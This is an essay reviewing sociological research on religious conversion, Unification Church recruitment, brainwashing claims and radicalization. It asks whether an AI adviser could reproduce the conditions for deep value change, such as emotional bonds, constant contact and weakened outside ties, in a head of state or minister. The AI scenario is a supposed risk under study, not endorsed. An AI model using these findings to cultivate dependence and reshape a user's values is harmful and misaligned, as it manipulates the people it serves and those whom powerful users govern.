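# Religious Conversion, Cult Recruitment and Radicalization as Models of Deep Value Change, and What an AI Adviser Could Reproduce

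## What counts as a change of deep values, and why conversion is used as a model

Religious conversion means giving up one ordered view of the world, with its values, for another. Psychologists and sociologists have studied it for more than a century, and since the 1960s much of their work has been on people who joined small new movements, which newspapers and worried parents called cults. Research on violent extremists took up many of the same questions. Researchers in these fields have repeatedly found that argument alone seldom led people to abandon their basic commitments. Close personal ties, weaker ties to everyone else, a new identity and long immersion usually came first. This now matters beyond religion because many people hold long daily conversations with AI systems, and heads of government can too.

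### Values, attitudes and beliefs about facts

Suppose a trade minister has supported a tariff on imported steel for years and then turns against it. The change may go no deeper than an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of one policy, person or act. Perhaps the minister has grown tired of the steel lobby, or the tariff has become an embarrassment to the party. The change may instead rest on a factual belief. The minister used to think the tariff saved more jobs than it destroyed, but has now seen how higher steel prices hurt car makers and concludes the opposite. The minister still wants work for the country's people, and drops the tariff for that reason.

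Deep values, or terminal commitments, are what a person treats as worth pursuing for its own sake and would give up other things to keep. If the minister once held that the state exists to serve everyone who lives in it, and now holds that it exists to serve one faith or the ruler's family, a deep value has changed. The tariff may well survive, but the minister would now keep or scrap it for a different purpose. The minister would also decide differently on many matters unrelated to steel, such as whom to arrest and whether to hold the next election. An observer who followed only the minister's votes on trade might not notice the change for years.

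Psychologists make much the same distinction. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes an attitude as a judgement of a particular object, and a value as an abstract ideal that holds across situations and matters more to a person's idea of who they are. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach pictured personality as a set of rings, with beliefs about oneself at the centre, values next to them and attitudes further out (Steinert, *Psychology and Value*, 2023). Deep values are close to what Rokeach called terminal values, which are desirable end-states. He distinguished these from instrumental values, such as politeness, which are ways of behaving that help a person reach those ends.

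Rokeach thought that everyone holds the same 18 terminal values but ranks them differently. If so, a change of deep values is usually a change of rank. For example, the minister may come to rank salvation, which they already valued, above everything else. A value can also keep its name and rank while its meaning changes. Hanel and colleagues describe a study in which people in Brazil, India and the UK gave quite different examples of what equality involves, from equal pay for women to treating all one's children alike. Similarly, a minister may keep saying that the state serves "the people" but come to include fewer people in that term.

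Researchers disagree about how far values can change. Hanel and colleagues report that some think a society's values are too deeply embedded in its circumstances to be changed deliberately, while others reject this as too pessimistic. Young Europeans did put more weight on values such as security and tradition after the 2008 financial crisis. Experimenters have also had some success using only a written message. In one experiment, an attack on equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did, perhaps because people rarely hear their values questioned and so put up little defence. In another study, participants who had first considered reasons for and against equality resisted such an attack better. However, these experiments measured questionnaire ratings, which participants can change without giving anything up.

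Converts are the better source for studying changes that require people to give something up. The political scientist Paul Cairney, quoted on the web page *deep core beliefs*, calls a change in the deep core unlikely and compares it to a religious conversion. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe officials and lobbyists as holding beliefs in three layers: a normative deep core, beliefs about a whole policy area, and narrow secondary beliefs. A belief about whom the state exists to serve is part of the deep core, while a belief about the right tariff on steel is secondary. Too few government ministers change their deep core beliefs to be studied as a group, but there are many religious converts, and sociologists have spent years among them.

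### Conversion, recruitment and radicalization

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) define conversion as a change from one ordered view of the world to another. They studied the first American followers of the Unification Church, a new religious movement from Korea. Their definition excludes believers whose existing faith only grows stronger. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) also include cases where an outlook that was marginal in someone's life becomes central, so that a nominal believer becomes a true one. This broader definition suits deep values better, because a churchgoer who begins to sacrifice career and friends for the faith has in practice given up whatever ordered their life before.

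Recruitment means joining a group. James Richardson, in the entry *Conversion* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, notes that scholars use "conversion" more for belief and "recruitment" more for participation. Radicalization means adopting an extremist outlook and, in some cases, accepting or using violence in support of it.

Any one of these can happen without the others. People join groups without converting. Several who professed belief in the Unification Church struck its core members as insincere, and the historian A. D. Nock described worshippers who took up new rites as a useful supplement to the old, with "a foot on each side of the fence." People also convert without doing much for a group. Lofland and Stark distinguished verbal converts, who sincerely professed the new belief but took no active part, from total converts, who also gave time, money and work. People can also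 convert without a recruiter. Lewis Rambo, a scholar of conversion, notes in PBS's *Lewis Rambo Extended Interview* that rabbis often discourage people who want to become Jews.

Radicalization can happen without conversion or joining a group. A solitary reader can adopt an extremist doctrine without joining anything. A nationalist who has always put the nation first may come to believe that only violence will save it, which changes a belief about means but not the deep value. Conversion and joining can also happen without radicalization, as when someone becomes a Quaker and renounces violence. Membership lists and arrest records are therefore poor measures of how many people have converted.

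### Four signs of a convert

The sociologists Snow and Machalek identified converts by the way they talked. Snow spent a year and a half as a participant observer in Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement of Japanese origin whose members chanted and recruited energetically, attending meetings about three nights a week and joining recruiting trips. Some members talked and reasoned quite differently from the rest, and Snow and Machalek drew four signs of conversion from how these members talked.

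Converts retell their past so that a life that once seemed decent becomes one of error or blindness. A married couple who had thought they were happy came to believe that barriers and illusions had stood between them, and a 16-year-old girl decided that she had been "really a bum." Converts drop some events, reinterpret others and occasionally add events that never happened. Snow and Machalek do not regard this as fraud, because converts are making their past fit what now seems plainly true to them.

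Converts also explain everything by one scheme. Most people use several kinds of explanation, and might blame one lost job on the boss and another on bad luck. Nichiren Shoshu converts traced their troubles to themselves, and one man applied the same explanation to prisons, race relations and the quarrel between Russia and America. Converts to political movements tend to shift the blame from themselves to the system. The writer Arthur Koestler, recalling his conversion to communism in 1931, wrote that there was now "an answer to every question." A person with such a scheme has decided on the cause before the event happens, so it is hard to see what event could count against the scheme.

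Members of the movement refused comparisons with other outlooks, even in small exchanges. When a newcomer remarked that the movement's recruiting was just like Christian witnessing, a convert of several years denied it, saying that their recruiting was an act of mercy, while proselytizing was pressure. When Snow called the movement's president charismatic, a middle-level leader took offense and replied that Kennedy and Martin Luther King had been charismatic, but the president was unique. Converts will use images that state what their faith is, such as "God is love," but they resist images that liken it to another faith, because a faith that resembles others has to compete with them.

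Being a convert shapes all of a person's other roles. A tennis player who had once found the game a joke felt at two tournaments that playing it served world peace. A born-again basketball player turned down a $400,000 professional contract and played for a Christian team instead. Parents complained that every subject they discussed with a son or daughter now led back to Jesus or karma.

Snow and Machalek hold that the signs of conversion lie in the form of a person's talk, not its content, so they should apply to politics and psychotherapy as well as religion. A government minister who has only dropped a tariff will show none of them. A minister whose deep values have changed may describe earlier years in office as blindness, blame bad harvests and bad press on the same enemy, take offence when a colleague compares the new cause with an older one, and run every department as part of the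 mission. The test can fail because people can learn to talk this way, and a discreet convert can avoid it. It therefore also requires evidence of how the person acts, especially what they have given up.

### Why converts' own accounts are weak evidence of causes

If converts retell their past, asking them why they converted is a doubtful way to find out, but it is the usual way. Outside observers rarely record a conversion as it happens, as Warburg notes in *Theorising conversion*, so researchers mostly collect their data afterwards. By then the convert sees the old life through the new outlook. Snow and Machalek call this a paradox because a basic feature of conversion distorts the evidence needed to explain it.

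McKinnon, in *The sociology of conversion narratives*, extends the point using the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of narrative. Anyone who tells a story already knows how it ends and selects the events that lead there. A conversion story needs a trouble, then a search, then a turning point, and Lofland and Stark's seven-condition model of conversion begins in that order. Lofland and Stark may therefore have recorded how people tell stories as much as how people convert. Almost everyone has had troubles that could open such a story, and the same person would pick out different events for a job interview or a divorce petition. Researchers could establish whether converts had been unhappier only by comparing them with similar people who did not convert, and McKinnon observes that few have done so.

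The objection is much stronger against some conditions than others. Only the convert can attest to inner distress, but other people can confirm a friendship with a member or a quarrel with parents. Lofland and Stark interviewed families, acquaintances and workmates, and observed the group for more than a year. McKinnon accepts that later research has largely confirmed one of their claims, that most converts had a relationship with someone in the group before they converted. Claims about ties and contact therefore deserve more trust than claims about what the convert felt beforehand. Conversations with AI systems can provide better evidence in this respect than most conversions do, because a saved log preserves what the person typed at the time, before anyone knew the outcome.

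### The question about AI, and the choice of cases

Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned from Process Models of Conversion?*, reviewed ten case studies of diverse groups and found only two conditions that seemed indispensable. One was an affective bond with members, meaning an emotional tie to particular people rather than agreement with their beliefs. The other was intensive interaction, meaning daily or even hourly contact with people already committed to the new outlook. Both take a lot of people's time, which has always limited how many people a movement could work on and for how long.

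An AI system has no such limit. An AI adviser, which a person consults repeatedly about decisions, or an AI companion, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, can answer at any hour for years. If changes of deep values depend on relationships and immersion, could such a system supply both, whether or not anyone intended it to? Could it also crowd out a person's outside ties, the close relationships with people who do not share the new outlook and might object to it?

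The answer matters more when the person has power. When a shop assistant adopts a new creed, the family bears most of the consequences. But when a head of state, a general or the owner of a large company does so, ministries, soldiers or staff carry out the new purpose, many of them without sharing it or knowing that it has changed. Courts and boards can check a policy they can see, but they can do little about a change of purpose that leaves this year's policies in place.

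Researchers cannot randomly assign people to a cult or a terrorist cell, so the most useful cases are those in which one condition is especially strong or is missing. The first American converts to the Unification Church show the conditions together, and a sociologist was present to observe them. The church's later workshops made the immersion more intense. Latter-day Saint missionaries bring the same message to strangers and to friends of members, so the effect of the message can be separated from the effect of knowing a member. Jihadist groups that recruit online do so without a recruiter physically present. Some members of the Westboro Baptist Church left after conversations on Twitter, even though most of their daily ties gave them reason to stay. The cases of NXIVM, a self-improvement company that drew in heiresses, and Park Geun-hye, the South Korean president who relied on a private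 confidante, help show whether wealth or high office protects people from such influence. Chatbot users who slid into delusions or extremist beliefs, and volunteers in trials of AI conversation, were talking to a machine.

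## The first American converts of the Unification Church and the seven conditions for conversion

The Unification Church had almost no American members when Lofland and Stark began to study it. Its founder, Sun Myung Moon, had won more than 5,000 converts in Korea since 1954. In 1959 one of them, Young Oon Kim, a former professor of social welfare with Methodist training, brought his message to a university town in the Pacific Northwest. She gained five fully committed converts in two years. After two women deserted their husbands and children for the group, local clergymen and the public turned against it, and in December 1960 it moved to a large city on the West Coast. Lofland, then a graduate student at Berkeley, observed the group closely from early 1962 to mid-1963.

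Members believed that God would restore the world to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. They typically lived together in houses and flats, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund, and spent all their spare time looking for converts. They had given up a great deal for a purpose they had not held before, so the group is a good case for studying changes in deep values.

By mid-1963 Lofland and Stark had counted 21 converts, most of them white, Protestant and under 35. They had full information on 15. They gave everyone a false name in their article, calling the missionary Miss Lee.

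### The funnel

Miss Lee's group wanted to convert the whole country, so in principle every American was a candidate. Lofland and Stark asked what narrowed this population down to 21 people, and answered with seven conditions:

1. lasting and acutely felt tension;
2. a religious way of understanding problems;
3. a search for a better religious answer than the churches offered;
4. a turning point in life at about the time of meeting the group;
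5. an affective bond with one or more members;
6. outside ties that were absent or too weak to interfere; and
7. intensive interaction with committed members.

They pictured the conditions as a funnel, with each one reducing the number of people still available. They thought all seven were necessary for full conversion and together sufficient. The conditions need not begin in this order. A man may have had no close friends for years, but this matters only when he is about to join a group that a close friend would have objected to.

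Lofland and Stark call tension, a religious outlook and seeking predisposing conditions, which describe the person before any contact with the group. The other four conditions are situational and depend on timing and on what happens among the newcomer, the members and everyone else the newcomer knows.

All the information Lofland and Stark had on the 21 converts agreed with the model. But they had built the model from these same people, so the agreement does not test it.

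### What the converts brought with them

Lofland and Stark use "tension" to mean a felt gap between the life a person imagines and the life they have. Minnie Mae, who had married at 15, wanted to go out dancing, while her husband wanted to watch television and fish. Merwin planned a financial empire and went bankrupt when the city condemned the boarding house he had just furnished. Elmer, who worked in a plywood factory, saw himself as a young Edison, but he had failed at college twice and could not speak above a whisper. Lofland and Stark accept that many Americans lived with worse troubles for longer, but claim that the converts felt theirs more acutely, and for longer, than most people do.

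Most unhappy people do something other than join a new religion, such as divorcing, drinking, working long hours or carrying on as before. Those who look for an explanation may find it in psychiatry or politics. Several people who met other conditions of the model took a psychiatric view of their troubles and did not convert. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital, and never decided whether to accept the religious or the psychiatric account of himself.

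The converts knew little about psychiatry or radical politics and tended to see religious meaning in events. They had given up on ordinary churches and begun to search elsewhere. One man went to Religious Science, a metaphysical church, in the morning and to a fundamentalist service in the evening. Yet the beliefs they all shared before converting were vague. They thought that spirits intervene in the world and that everything and everyone exists for some purpose. Most expected a "New Age" to arrive gradually, and they came to expect the end of the existing order within a few years only when they converted. Much of the content of their new outlook therefore came from the group.

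They also met the group when old obligations had lapsed, which left them with time for something new and some reason to want it. Bertha, the first American convert, had just arrived in a strange town, and Minnie Mae no longer had a small child at home. Other converts included a graduate student who had just failed his qualifying examinations and a 17-year-old just out of high school.

### Friendship before belief

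Converts became attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful, or even "way out." Miss Lee's conversion in Korea had followed the same pattern. She had been bedridden when a servant took her to see Moon. She recovered, felt happy among the people around him, and lived in his house because she enjoyed his company, although by her own account she "could not agree with the message intellectually." She decided only later that it was true.

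That is a convert's recollection from years later. The evidence on Lester, a graduate student in linguistics and the most intellectual of the American converts, is better because he spoke to an observer during his conversion. Some weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee, Lester said that he had not yet fully reconciled the doctrine with his intellect, but that she kept answering his questions and he was beginning to close the holes he had found in it. Argument clearly played a part, but Lester heard the arguments over many weeks from someone he was already devoted to, and he had committed himself before she finished making them. Lofland and Stark describe final conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends."

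The first conversions spread through existing friendships. Bertha formed a bond with Miss Lee and was followed by her neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice, Alice's husband Merwin, and Merwin's workmate Elmer. In other cases the bond formed almost at once. At a religious retreat, a young housewife felt a powerful love for Lester, whom she had first seen the night before. Lester was posing as another seeker to find recruits, which was the group's main method at the time. Several such attachments had a sexual undertone. They could keep someone listening, but quite a few led to no conversion.

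### Outside ties, and the student who withdrew

Most converts had nobody nearby who was likely to stop them. Many people in the local religious groups knew and appreciated Lester, but none was a personal friend. Other converts had friends who were also seekers and encouraged them to keep investigating. Some converts were close to people who lived far away, and kept quiet about the group. A German immigrant in his early thirties was strongly attached to his mother in Germany, but wrote to her about the group only months after he had firmly accepted its teaching. She disowned him, but he had already made up his mind.

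Objections that came late could even strengthen the belief. A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma wrote his family a long letter about the movement, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He called her reply the deepest hurt he had ever felt. Then he remembered that other members had lost their families too and that Jesus had suffered rejection, and he concluded that he now understood God's grief better. Through the doctrine, he could read his mother's disapproval as a sign that he was on the right path. She might have had more effect if she had been living with him a few months earlier, when he was still undecided.

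The case of a newly married student at the local state university suggests as much. He grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and tentatively began to express the group's beliefs. His wife tried to accept them too, but at meetings she seemed nervous, embarrassed and even ashamed. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group. He still thought the message was probably true, and did not lose all belief in it until months later.

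He had to choose between two attachments and chose his wife, though nobody had refuted the doctrine when he left. His belief faded once he stopped seeing the people who shared it. Lester had moved the opposite way, committing himself to Miss Lee while he still had doubts. Both men's beliefs later changed to fit their relationships. A single withdrawal cannot show how often a spouse has this effect, but the case is valuable because Lofland and Stark recorded so few people who nearly converted.

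### How daily contact turned verbal converts into total converts

According to Lofland and Stark, the first six conditions could bring a person to sincere verbal conversion, but only intensive interaction turned that person into a total convert. Members understood this and gave the highest priority to persuading verbal converts, and even people who were just interested, to move into the group's shared houses.

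Living with members gave converts constant practice in using the doctrine. Members explained even the smallest everyday events as moves in a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at the centre. Because all these explanations pointed to an imminent end, helping came to seem necessary, and members talked constantly about the need for more converts. When someone began to doubt, a firm believer called the doubt an "attack of Satan" and helped the person through it. Verbal converts who lived apart from the group missed all this, and went on believing the doctrine without doing anything for it.

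In the Pacific Northwest, Miss Lee won verbal conversions from Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer many months before any of them gave the group much. Then she and Elmer moved into Alice and Merwin's house, within a few dozen yards of Minnie Mae and Bertha. With Miss Lee there every day, the five became more and more absorbed in the group's activities, until they were giving it all their time and possessions.

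The German immigrant's older sister took longer to reach that point of daily contact. She was unmarried, had her own apartment, and came to take the doctrine seriously but without much warmth. Members pressured her for about 11 months, sometimes subtly and sometimes not, before she moved into the shared house. Within two months she was totally dedicated. During the second month, though previously reserved, she gave an ecstatic testimonial in which she asked why she had not cut off her self-centred life earlier. She later returned to Germany as a missionary.

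The contrast between 11 months and two months is striking, but she may have agreed to move because her belief was already growing, in which case living in the house would explain less of her conversion. This objection applies less to the events in the Pacific Northwest, because Miss Lee was the one who moved, although Alice and Merwin still had to let her in. Minnie Mae and Bertha became total converts without leaving home to live with her.

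### A test on American Buddhists

Snow and Phillips (1980) point out in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* that Lofland at first called the model's application "universal." According to Breschel's encyclopedia entry *Lofland, John*, Lofland later maintained that he had meant it only as an example of how to build a model for one movement. By then other researchers were applying it to all kinds of groups. Richardson, in his entry on conversion in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, calls it the most cited model in the history of the field.

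Snow and Phillips tested the seven conditions on Nichiren Shoshu of America, the Buddhist movement in which Snow had spent a year and a half. It was a useful contrast to the Unification Church because its members did not live communally and its leaders had worked for years to make it respectable. Snow and Phillips took a random sample of 504 testimonies that members had published in the movement's newspaper between 1966 and 1974. Of these, 330 gave usable information on how the person had joined and how they had previously dealt with problems. Snow also had his observations and long interviews with 15 core members.

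The evidence for the predisposing conditions was weak. Members reported having about three personal problems each before they joined, but this gives little support to the idea of tension because such problems were also common among other Americans. In a 1957 national survey, about 41% of adults reported marital problems and 19% said they had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. Some members had not noticed their problems until after they joined. One young man had thought he was "pretty cool," and learned through chanting that his life had been "just a dead thing."

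Only 22% had previously seen their problems in religious terms, while 35% had relied on physical remedies such as drugs, diet or exercise. Others had looked to psychiatry or politics. A 23-year-old woman who had considered herself a political revolutionary came to believe that the real revolution was the one she brought about in herself by chanting. Evidently, people could adopt the movement's outlook even if they had started with a very different one.

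Turning points were common but hard to interpret. Almost three quarters of the sample mentioned a lost job, a divorce, a brush with death or something similar, yet members seldom called these events turning points. They reserved the term for moments of deeper commitment to the movement. A middle-aged nurse, for example, used it for a convention she attended after she had been a member for some time.

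Affective bonds had much stronger support. Friends had recruited 58% of the sample and relatives another 24%, so 82% had come in through someone they already knew. The same was true of 13 of the 15 most active members in Snow's local group. Strangers had recruited the rest from the street, and Snow's impression was that these recruits converted only if they then made a friend in the movement. Snow and Phillips suggest that friends matter because a friend can tell a person about a group they would never have heard of, makes its message more believable, and is harder to refuse.

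The movement also arranged intensive interaction without shared housing, through discussion meetings on four evenings a week. Each new member had a junior group leader, usually the person who had recruited them, who was supposed to build a warm and close relationship with them and learn what they hoped for. The leader answered questions, visited the newcomer at home to correct their chanting, coaxed them to meetings and took them out recruiting. Members believed that a newcomer who lost this link would probably fall away. Newcomers could do all this while keeping an ordinary job, so the contact that Lofland and Stark thought necessary for total conversion does not require a person to leave home or work, if someone committed is in touch with them often enough.

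Snow and Phillips found no sign that members had to weaken their outside ties, and members said that these ties had, if anything, improved. They learned from the doctrine of karma to blame themselves for their misfortunes, and one woman stopped criticizing her roommate after deciding that the faults she had complained of were her own. Leaders also told members to cultivate friends and relatives as possible recruits. The testimonies come from a newspaper that the movement used for recruiting, so they probably make family life sound smoother than it was. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that converts must first lose their other friends.

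### Ten groups compared

Greil and Rudy reviewed ten case studies, including those of the Unification Church, Nichiren Shoshu, Hare Krishna and a metaphysical church whose members held middle-class jobs. To find out when each condition applied, they recorded whether each group was publicly stigmatized and whether it required members to break radically with their former roles, such as by leaving a family, a job or a college. The table gives their findings on the three conditions that concern relationships.

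| Group | Stigma and a radical break with former roles | Affective bonds with members | Outside ties absent or neutralized | Intensive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unification Church | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hare Krishna | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divine Light Mission (followers of an Indian guru) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christ Communal Organization (Jesus People) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
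| A UFO cult | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Church of the Sun (metaphysical) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crusade House (fundamentalist Christian) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Levites (a Mormon breakaway group) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nichiren Shoshu | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mormons | No | No | No | No evidence |

Affective bonds mattered in eight of the ten groups, and absent or neutralized outside ties mattered in six. Greil and Rudy write that intensive interaction was important in all ten, but in their table they entered "no evidence" for the Mormons. The UFO cult is also doubtful. Greil and Rudy count it because members had to make the group the focus of everything they did, but it did not encourage them to spend much time together, so they were highly involved without necessarily having daily contact with other believers. On a strict reading, there is clear support for both bonds and intensive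 interaction in the same eight groups.

Outside ties, by contrast, were absent or neutralized in all five stigmatized groups but in only one of the five respectable ones, the Church of the Sun. Its members had never had many close ties, and the church put little pressure on them to drop friends.

Greil and Rudy offer two explanations. Someone who leaves a job and a family to live a wholly new life loses contact with the people in the old one, whether or not anyone intends it. Friends and relatives are also likely to attack an outlook that society thinks strange, so a group may have to keep new members away from them for the belief to last. A respectable group has less to fear from a convert's friends, who may even help if they approve. Richardson and his colleagues found that some parents were pleased when their children joined a fundamentalist Christian group.

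The comparison cannot show which explanation matters more, because the same five groups both carried a stigma and demanded a radical break. Ten groups is also a very small sample, and Greil and Rudy had to reduce differences of degree to a yes or a no. Even so, the pattern is plausible and agrees with what Snow saw. It also suggests that isolation from friends and colleagues may not be needed for an AI adviser to change a person's outlook, where consulting it is an ordinary part of work and requires no change in the person's way of life. In that case, friends would see nothing odd in the habit and have no reason to object to it.

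Greil and Rudy concluded that there is no single process of conversion, and that sociologists should stop looking for a fixed sequence of stages. They thought that in all cases people come to see the world as their new circle sees it. They saw nothing specifically religious in this, and had found similar arrangements in Alcoholics Anonymous. Kox, Meeus and 't Hart (1991) came to a similar view of the sequence in *Religious Conversion of Adolescents*, a later test in the Netherlands. Among 92 young people, they found the seven conditions fairly adequate as a list but not as an account of the process. Religious groups had attracted these adolescents by offering a satisfying personal network and a new perspective on life, which freed them from being caught up in their own problems.

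### The missing non-converts

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who joined, so it is easy to mistake a common experience for a cause. The sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholic Pentecostals with a matched sample of people outside the movement and found that many in both groups reported high levels of stress. Greil and Rudy therefore doubted that tension was a condition for conversion. They had similar doubts about turning points, because converts decide afterwards which events to call turning points.

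The same objection applies to friendship, though less severely. Snow and Phillips found that 82% of their sample had joined through a friend or relative. If 82% of the people whom members invited were also friends and relatives, then knowing a member did not make people more likely to accept. The figure would show only whom members found it easiest to ask. Settling this would require counting the friends who said no, and Stark came to regret that he and Lofland had not done so. In *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, Pitchford, Bader and Stark admit that the original study collected "far too little information on nonconverts" to test its explanation thoroughly. Testing the claim that the seven conditions are sufficient requires a search for people who met all seven and did not convert.

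Greil and Rudy also criticize researchers for treating joining a group as proof of believing its teachings. The study of the Mormons, for instance, presented no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed. At Crusade House, only about half the residents had changed their behaviour drastically. Active members of the UFO cult privately doubted what its leaders taught, and some people committed themselves to Hare Krishna long before they understood its ideas. A researcher who counts every member of such a group as a convert may be trying to explain a change that some of them never underwent.

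This criticism helps defend the claim about affective bonds, because conversion is doubtful in the two groups where bonds did not matter, the Mormons and the UFO cult. Snow and Phillips make the same defence for the UFO cult, arguing that its recruits already held its general outlook and were continuing an earlier search. The argument is reasonable, but if researchers dismiss every exception as something less than a true conversion, no evidence could count against the claim. They would need to measure the change in outlook separately, before asking whether the person had made friends.

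The UFO cult is still a difficult case, because its recruits broke with their former lives with hardly any emotional tie to the other members. Perhaps people who already hold most of an outlook can act drastically on it without a friend to lead them, and need the friend only to adopt an outlook that is foreign to them. The Nichiren Shoshu members who had previously looked to politics or psychiatry are better evidence about adopting a foreign outlook, and nearly all the active members Snow knew had joined through somebody close to them.

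Lofland himself came to think that the model made converts too passive. In 1978 he urged students to examine "how people go about converting themselves," and Richardson reports that later researchers found recruits comparing alternatives, sometimes quite systematically, and negotiating over what they would have to do and believe. Snow and Phillips accept that most converts were curious at first and that hardly any acted under compulsion, but they argue that curiosity explains only why a person went to a first meeting. People are curious about many things, and one of these becomes what a person lives for only after long and close contact with believers.

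## Unification Church workshops and the dispute over brainwashing

By the 1970s the Unification Church recruited people by inviting them to residential workshops, instead of relying on a missionary who moved in with her converts. The organizers decided whom guests talked to and how they spent their time. Intensive interaction, the last of Lofland and Stark's seven conditions for conversion, could now begin on the first evening. Newspapers and worried parents believed that hardly anyone could resist such treatment, and called it brainwashing. The workshops also let researchers count the people who attended and then went home, which they had not been able to do with the early group.

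### Thought reform in Chinese camps and prisons

Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA employee, introduced Western readers to the word "brainwashing", a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao* ("wash brain"). *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* (Kent and Lindquist, 2020) describes a brainwashing programme as combining harsh punishment, forced confession, isolation, hard labour and intense study of doctrine. Chinese officials used such methods on Westerners in their prisons, and put captured American soldiers through political indoctrination during the Korean War.

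The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the psychologist Edgar Schein studied people who had been through this treatment and published their main findings in 1961. Lifton called it thought reform, and Schein called it coercive persuasion. Prisoners had to denounce their old selves, confess, and repeatedly revise their confessions, while their captors alternated between attacks and leniency. Lifton noted that the Chinese Communists regarded the process as morally uplifting and even therapeutic.

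Only two of Lifton's 40 subjects and one or two of Schein's 15 came out of thought reform expressing sympathy for communism, and none of them became a Communist. Most had complied without believing, and those who were influenced at all had leaned toward communism before their arrest. This summary comes from the psychologist Dick Anthony, a determined critic of brainwashing theories, who had a motive to make the results look weak. But the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, whose theory of brainwashing Anthony was attacking, reads the two studies the same way. Zablocki (2005) does not think that thought reform could convert anyone to communism, or that Schein and Lifton thought it could.

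The soldiers' record is similar. Of the approximately 4,400 American prisoners who survived captivity, 21, or about one in 200, refused to go home when the war ended in 1953. Even these men had not necessarily converted, since a prisoner who had informed on others might have stayed because he feared a court martial.

The captors controlled the prisoners' food, company and news, often for years, and could threaten them with death. But force gave prisoners a reason to profess communism whether or not they believed in it, and that reason disappeared when they were released. Workshop guests had no such reason to pretend. The failure of the camps therefore does not show that friendlier immersion would also fail.

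### Counting the people who went home

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, began her study of the Unification Church because a member asked her to. Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that he was worried that another sociologist had learned about the movement only from the press and a disaffected former member. Barker insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could choose interviewees at random. Agreeing on these terms took about two years. Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and to comparison groups. Field, in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists samples of 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who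 applied to attend.

The workshops gave the church almost complete control of the setting. Barker's *In God's Name* describes a residential weekend cut off from the outside world, where guests had little chance to talk to one another without a member present, and a member was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom. Members also flattered their guests constantly. *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book on the study, repeats Barker's story of being told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose and receiving a rose in San Francisco as "beautiful person of the weekend." Members also held back important information about the church, and 18% of American members admitted that they had not realized whose church it was until after they joined.

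Barker defined a choice as a decision between options that a person can imagine, guided by that person's experience and existing values. If the environment alone decided the outcome, as the press suggested, everyone who attended a workshop should join the church, a prediction that her count could refute.

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended a workshop in the London area in 1979. By her account, 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. Sexton reports from the book that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

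Barker also compared the people who joined with those who did not, and both groups with people of similar age and background who had no connection with the church. She found no sign that the converts were especially weak or suggestible. They were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and many had been looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. In this respect they resembled Lofland and Stark's converts more than the Buddhists whom Snow and Phillips studied. Members differed most from the rest in their answers to a question about their ideals when they met the church, often choosing "'Something' but did not know what." However, like other converts looking back, some may have exaggerated how aimless they had been.

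At about the same time, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 potential converts in the United States and got results that Barker calls remarkably similar. He found that those who did not join had more affiliations outside the church. This is better evidence about outside ties than most of what Lofland and Stark had, because it compares people who attended the same kind of workshop and made different decisions. But people with many outside ties may differ in other ways that make them less likely to join, such as being more content with their lives, so the comparison cannot show how much the ties themselves kept people from joining.

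### Is 4% a small number?

Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain membership of the church. Barker (1986) reports in *Religious Movements* that most sociologists dismissed the brainwashing thesis, while its supporters were mainly psychologists and psychiatrists. The dispute mattered in practice because some parents paid tens of thousands of dollars or pounds to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped their adult children and held them until they renounced the movement. This might look like a rescue if nobody could resist the church's methods or recover from them unaided, but not if people joined and left by choice.

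Her figures refute the claim that the workshops were irresistible, but they do not show that the workshops had little effect. Members were expected to give up their possessions and careers, and Barker's *Living Divine Principle* describes how they might work 16 hours a day or more selling literature or flowers in the street, without pay or holidays. Hardly any young graduates would have started to live like this without some contact with the movement. Two years after a weekend course, 40 people in 1,000 were doing so, which can reasonably be called a high yield.

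Defenders of mind control make this argument by comparing the workshops with the evangelist Billy Graham's crusades, where about 1% of the audience came forward and then went back to their homes and jobs. The comparison makes the workshops look more effective than they were, because people who agree to spend a weekend with a group are already more interested than people who sit in a stadium. Of everyone who visited a Unification centre even once, fewer than one in 200 belonged to the movement two years later. The 4% who stayed had also spent two years among believers by then, so their membership was not the effect of the weekend alone.

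Whether such a yield is high enough also depends on the recruiter's goal. A church that will accept almost anyone can grow if it wins four people in 100 and keeps inviting more. Someone who wants to change the deep values of one particular minister would probably fail at similar odds. But four per cent is an average, and Galanter's results suggest that the odds would be better with a minister who had few close ties.

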